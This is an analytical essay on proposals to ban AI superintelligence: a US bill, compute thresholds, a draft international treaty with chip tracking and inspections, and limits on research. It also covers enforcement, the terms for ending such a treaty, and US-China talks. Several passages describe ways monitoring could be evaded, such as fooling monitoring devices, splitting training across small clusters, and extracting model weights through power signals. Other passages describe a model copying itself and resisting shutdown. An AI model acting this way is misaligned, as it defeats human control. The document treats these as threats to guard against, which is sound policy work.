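The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. In the press release, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence and have a new federal department supervise their removal. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But a general-purpose system uses the same skill to find a flaw in a program whether the goal is to repair the flaw or exploit it. If developers can't remove the forbidden capability without removing the useful one, the bill would give up more of AI's benefits than its supporters suggest.

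Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes what systems could do instead of harm they have done. This objection is less convincing, because any preventive law does the same. Possessing nerve agent, for example, is a crime even if no one has been hurt.

A better objection is that the penalties could punish developers for capabilities they didn't foresee. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But developers often discover what a system can do only after they have trained it. A chemist making a mirror cell knows what she is making, whereas a company might train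 a better programming assistant and then find that it is also good at breaking into computer systems. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is illegal, so a prosecutor would need to show that the company should have known.

The bill is unlikely to reach a courtroom. It has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse unless it passes before that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He says the September bill already targets this process, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Schlangen points out that the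 September bill uses the phrase only once and doesn't define it, so a narrower bill would still need to define it.

### Counting operations

A compute threshold avoids much of this uncertainty. Before a training run begins, developers can calculate how many arithmetic operations it will take, so they know whether it is legal.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and be monitored. Smaller runs would face neither requirement. Their draft would also forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

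These numbers are reasonably consistent. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 performs 8 × 10¹⁵. Somebody using it could reach the monitored level in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the forbidden one.

Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous system. Some published models were trained with more computing than the limit allows, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using these models but could not train new ones on the same scale. The rule is easy to apply, but in exchange it forbids some systems that would almost certainly be harmless.

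Other laws use similar thresholds but attach different consequences to them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be illegal under the draft agreement and would bring its developer extra duties in Europe, but it would be too small for California's law to cover.

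The threshold would also permit more capable models over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a model at the draft's legal limit could then do what had previously taken 10²⁵ operations. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would extend the law to more developers and more ordinary research.

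Scher and colleagues expect this and would let the members change the thresholds. They would also forbid research that makes AI more capable, which requires another definition. Somebody would have to judge whether a new statistical method advances AI towards superintelligence, makes weather forecasts cheaper, or does both. Counting operations therefore only postpones the problem of defining dangerous progress.

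### Concrete or relevant

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organizations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more open about what they were doing.

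One participant, a forecasting researcher, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but the test can flag harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the fear much better, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. Another participant expected the change to be gradual, in which case there may be no natural place to draw a line.

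Several of their objections restate Collingridge's dilemma. A former employee of a leading company said that lines drawn too early could hold back useful work and lines drawn too late would be useless. A researcher who still works at one expected that any threshold chosen in advance would look "pretty silly" afterwards. But another former employee called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." That is a fair defence of crude rules, because companies have less room to argue their way around a simple rule.

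The participants were not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through personal contacts. They also used an AI model to help sort the answers. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" by developers or governments, which is weaker than a prohibition, so support for a ban on the whole technology may well have been lower.

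Openness is a sensible first step when people don't yet know what to forbid, because it may help them decide. But a company can report its progress accurately and still continue developing the technology.

### What existing law forbids

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices, including social scoring, manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

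Legislators could write these prohibitions because they knew what the practices looked like, and some governments and companies were already engaged in them. Even so, they had to add exceptions, such as one that lets police use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnapping victim. None of the prohibitions depends on how capable an AI system is. A company that trained a superintelligence in Europe would have to assess and reduce its risks, but the training would not violate any of these prohibitions.

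*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

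This is partly because none of the 20 had a company at the frontier of AI, so they could not control how anyone built the most advanced models. But the pattern also supports the view that legislators find it easier to forbid conduct than capability. As a result, Schwab and colleagues write, "enforcement waits on harm." Enforcement after the fact is tolerable for social scoring, because a court can stop the practice, but it is useless against a system that kills everyone.

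California's law uses the category of "catastrophic risk," but it imposes duties on developers rather than banning a technology. A comparison of Californian and European accident-reporting rules, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the rules did not require companies to report near misses and provided no way to prioritize incidents whose harm would be irreversible. Governments could fix both problems without first agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

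### A deadline for the world

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to go further and agree on international red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms," by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing.

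The campaign offers examples of lines but does not insist on any of them. Some would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or letting it impersonate humans without disclosing that it is AI. Others would prohibit developing systems with certain capabilities, such as a system that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human permission, or one that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. The examples do not include a ban on superintelligence as such.

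The examples about use are mostly clear enough for a treaty, since a government either lets software launch its missiles or doesn't. The examples about ability have the same weakness as the American bill. A program that can rent a server and copy files to it may already be able to replicate, and "significantly" doesn't specify how much self-improvement is forbidden. Some of the proposed lines also forbid only deploying a system, so a company could argue that a model kept for its own research was never deployed. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal use.

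The organizers report that six kinds of danger came up independently at every workshop, including loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. That is encouraging, but governments can share a fear for years without agreeing on how to word a prohibition. Autonomous weapons are also on the campaign's list and already exist, yet members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have given themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord about them.

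Governments had not agreed on the red lines by the autumn of 2026. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The deadline was probably never realistic, since in the organizers' own outline, a UN resolution or a group of willing countries would only open treaty negotiations by the end of 2026.

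## Can a global ban be checked, enforced and kept?

A treaty against superintelligence would need a workable definition of it. Governments would also have to detect and punish violations, and either bring in the countries that refused to sign or deter them from building it. They would have to keep this up for decades, while the technology became cheaper to build.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that they want nearly every country to join, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if China stopped too. An Executive Council would be in control, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

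### Finding the chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can look for the hardware even though they cannot see the algorithm. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100s (or their equivalent) into facilities that it declared to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them. Inspectors would also oversee the destruction of broken chips, because a chip that a company reported as scrap might be running elsewhere.

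Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could still reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days, if each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Police could search for such sites using sales records and informants, but a government that wanted to cheat could stop its own police from looking.

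New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. China complicates this because it has its own chip industry and claims Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

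Scher and colleagues also cite older precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to provide inventories of their largest warships. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh departing trucks and X-ray some of them. They acknowledge that these precedents show that governments can accept such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. For example, a truck that could hold only one missile could hold thousands of chips.

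### Watching what the chips do

The draft would let people go on using existing AI systems, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model (inference) from training a new one. With current methods, chips must exchange far more data during training than during inference. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between the chips, which would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

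The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Military data centres would be harder to monitor, because neither the United States nor China wants the other's inspectors inside its own. The draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have the same power over investigations of biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council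 votes to stop it.

The draft partly makes up for this weakness. The two countries would gather their own intelligence, and members would promise not to hide activities from one another's satellites. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A secret project needs skilled staff, and some of them may fear superintelligence enough to report the project.

### How fast a limit loses its force

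Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table starts with a model that needs 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit, and shows how long training would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

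| Years from now | Operations if the requirement falls threefold a year | Time on 16 chips | Operations if it falls sixfold a year | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 40 years | 10²⁵ | 40 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 years | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6 months | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 11 days |

After four years at the sixfold rate, training the model would also take fewer than the 10²² operations at which the draft starts to require approval, so someone could legally train it without telling anybody.

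Nobody knows how fast the computation needed to train an AI model of a given capability is falling. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, which is close to the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. Ho's uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A thousandfold fall, from 10²⁵ operations to 10²², would take 6.3 years at Barnett's lowest rate and 1.7 years at the highest.

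Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary improvement. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the measured gains depend on training at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. If that is right, a limit on large training runs would last longer than the table suggests.

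All these estimates cover a period when companies were spending heavily to make training more efficient. A ban on that work should slow the decline. If the ban cut the annual improvement to 1.5-fold, a thousandfold decline would take 17 years.

### Forbidding research

To slow this erosion, the draft's restrictions on AI research also cover work on better chips and on training one model across many scattered sites. Nobody could fund, publish or teach research in the prohibited categories. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate models, would remain legal.

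Each government would set up an agency to penalize violators. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, check where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

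The obvious objection to restricting research is that it would damage open science. Researchers find one another's mistakes by reading published work, and a law against teaching an idea is an extreme measure in a free country. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." They reply that a limit on computing alone would eventually fail, because ordinary home computers would become powerful enough to train dangerous systems. Governments would then have to monitor home computers too, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. This is a good reply to someone who wants a long halt without a research ban, but it is not a reason to accept the halt itself.

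The historical precedents for controlling weapons knowledge are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even at a private company. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. After the Cold War, an international centre found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills.

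Scher and colleagues also mention American export controls on cryptography, but that case weakens their argument. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet in 1991 despite the rules, and its supporters later exported the code as a printed book. Nuclear secrecy has mattered less than it might have, because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium. The scarcity of chips would protect an AI ban in a similar way, but only until better algorithms removed the need for large numbers of chips.

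A research ban might also hold back work on making AI safe, since safety researchers often use the same methods as the researchers it would restrict. The draft would allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but officials would have to decide which experiments qualified. If they were too strict, researchers would make less progress on safety in the years the ban gained.

### Countries that refuse

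A country that stayed outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them from members. Joining would restore access, which is the draft's main incentive to join. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans on a country that seemed to be building superintelligence.

If those measures failed, the draft would authorize "Protective Actions," including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the danger ended. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Members would agree in advance not to treat a strike that followed these rules as aggression.

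Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: the Stuxnet computer program, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010; the American bombing of Iraq in 1998; and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in a country that has them, such as Russia, China or the United States, might start a nuclear war.

Scher and colleagues answer that stating the threat openly makes it more likely to deter, so nobody has to carry it out. Barnett adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules abroad. That may be true of the attacker, but the target may not share the fear. A government that had never signed the treaty would see foreign missiles hitting its industry, and it would have no reason to accept a clause that calls the strike defensive.

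The case for a strike also depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and bombing it has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion. The strike prevents 800 million expected deaths and causes 100 million. But if there is only a 10 per cent chance that the project exists, the strike prevents 80 million expected deaths and still causes 100 million. American intelligence agencies have been wrong about weapons before, in Sudan and Iraq.

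Scher and colleagues mention gentler options they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or require every new chip to get regular permission from several countries to keep working. Withholding permission from a nuclear power is much safer than bombing it. But the governments would need hardware that a hostile state could not tamper with. Scher and colleagues think developing such security would take another two to five years, and companies would then have to produce the chips or modify old ones.

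### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, separately asks whether governments that don't want a ban today could still impose one later. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Route | How it would happen | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | |
| Existing chips disappear from view | Smugglers, stockpiling and military secrecy leave too many chips untracked | With difficulty |
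| New chips become hard to track | Chip factories spread to more countries, or production becomes simpler | With difficulty |
| Monitoring stops being credible | Owners fool the devices, or rivals suspect that they have | Yes |
| **Limits on training** | | |
| Scattered training | Developers train one model across many small, permitted clusters | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms | Dangerous models need less and less computing | Almost impossible |
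| New kinds of AI | A new method needs little computing, or existing models become dangerous when people run them for longer | Almost impossible |
| Failed research restrictions | Researchers move abroad or join secret state programmes | With difficulty |
| **Dangerous models** | | |
| Development | A company trains a dangerous model, even if it keeps the model private | Almost impossible |
| Release | Someone publishes or steals the model | Almost impossible |
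| Independent spread | The model copies itself to new computers and evades attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| **Politics** | | |
| Dependence | Businesses, armies and the public come to rely on AI and its progress | With difficulty |
| Company influence | AI companies grow richer and lobby against limits | Yes |
| Refusal of inspections | Major powers won't admit one another's inspectors | Yes |
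| Weak enforcement | Governments are unwilling to punish violations | Yes |
| Geopolitical change | More countries become AI powers, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgment. Three of the four problems he considers reversible are political. This is only somewhat encouraging, because governments that refuse inspections could in principle change their position but might not do so for decades. The five problems he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve methods or software, which are hard to take back once people have them.

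Barnett defines a dangerous model as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, or could greatly help people build a system that could. This includes what the model could do after someone modified it. Training a leading model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but people can run it on a few, so watching the large data centres is no longer enough once the model exists.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Training spreads many copies of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, across chips, and developers save more copies as it runs. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even with a tamper-proof record of the training, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's power use or other physical signals, which would be easiest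 for the developer's own staff.

Inspectors who watch a country destroy its chemical weapons can compare the tonnes destroyed with production records, and a theft leaves a shortage. Copying an AI model leaves no shortage, because the original file stays where it was. Even if a company honestly deleted every copy, its rivals would still have reason to suspect that one survived. Barnett concludes that a government worried about such a model has to act before anyone trains it, although nobody knows exactly when that will be.

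This kind of argument can support acting at almost any time, so the drawbacks of the early steps matter. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip factories in few countries, requiring companies to report their systems' abilities, developing better monitors, and talking to China. Most of these steps would also help governments license AI or slow it down, so they could be worth taking even without a ban. Keeping chip factories in few countries is harder to justify to the rest, because it preserves the power of the countries that have them.

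### How a ban should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how an agreement on computing between NATO's members and China should end. It reviews earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none defines what would fulfil its purpose and so end the treaty. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

An AI ban should include conditions for lifting it, because most people who want one expect it to end eventually. The right conditions depend on what the ban is for. If governments fear losing control of AI, they might require researchers to explain a model's behaviour or prove that it is safe. If they mainly fear terrorists, they might ask whether well-paid testers can still make a model produce dangerous instructions. If they fear mass unemployment, they would want plans for supporting workers. Countries that joined for different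 reasons will disagree about when to lift the ban, so they need to agree on its purpose as well as its limits.

Finke thinks the test should, above all, accurately reflect the danger. Second, it should leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to join and comply. Third, everyone should be able to see easily whether it has been met. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether the technology is safe. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its verdict. A long period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the permitted systems would be less capable than the forbidden ones. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an accident on purpose.

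Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members still disagreed after five years, they could extend it by two years or end it. A country could give four months' notice to withdraw because of extraordinary events, about as long as the fastest major data centre took to build. The short notice would let members respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up.

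Scher and colleagues chose nearly opposite terms. Their agreement would have no end date, and a country leaving it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. They admit that this goes beyond earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finke's terms suit a pause meant to allow time to learn more. They are less well suited to a ban meant to prevent extinction, because a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to run out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits stay in place unless the council agrees to change them, so a single member could keep them long after the danger had passed. If the danger is extinction, it is better to risk keeping the limits too long than to risk letting them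 end too soon.

A long ban might also fail suddenly. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, the limits expired at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history. An AI ban could collapse much faster because the chips would already exist. At the rate used above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit in under six hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. Requiring a year's notice wouldn't help if the departing country ignored the requirement, and its rivals would have strong reason to race.

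Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps instead of all at once. The draft would also let the council cap chip production. A more drastic option is to destroy the existing chips and close the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would also lose today's AI. The risk that a ban might suddenly fail is a good reason to limit the stock of chips while it lasts, but a weaker argument against the ban itself, since the race is already under way without a ban.

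### Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China has proposed anything like the draft. In September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue," but both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

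On 10 November the U.S. treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

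Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." This extends a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the other accounts of the meeting do not mention them.

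These steps are modest but useful. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines between the two governments among measures that could prepare for a treaty. But an incident channel depends on each government reporting its own accidents, and a promise about military decisions restricts how armies use AI without limiting how companies train it. Nothing announced so far would let either country inspect the other's data centres.

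The dispute over chips makes such inspections harder to negotiate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they qualify for an exemption for US-based companies. China threatened countermeasures.

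Both a treaty and these export rules require officials to know where chips go. But the United States is using that knowledge to hold China back, so China has reason to suspect that a treaty would serve the same purpose, much as the Soviet Union suspected the Baruch Plan. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow later accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite their deep mistrust. They did so after decades of building weapons, whereas an AI ban would have to be in place before anyone built what it forbids. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
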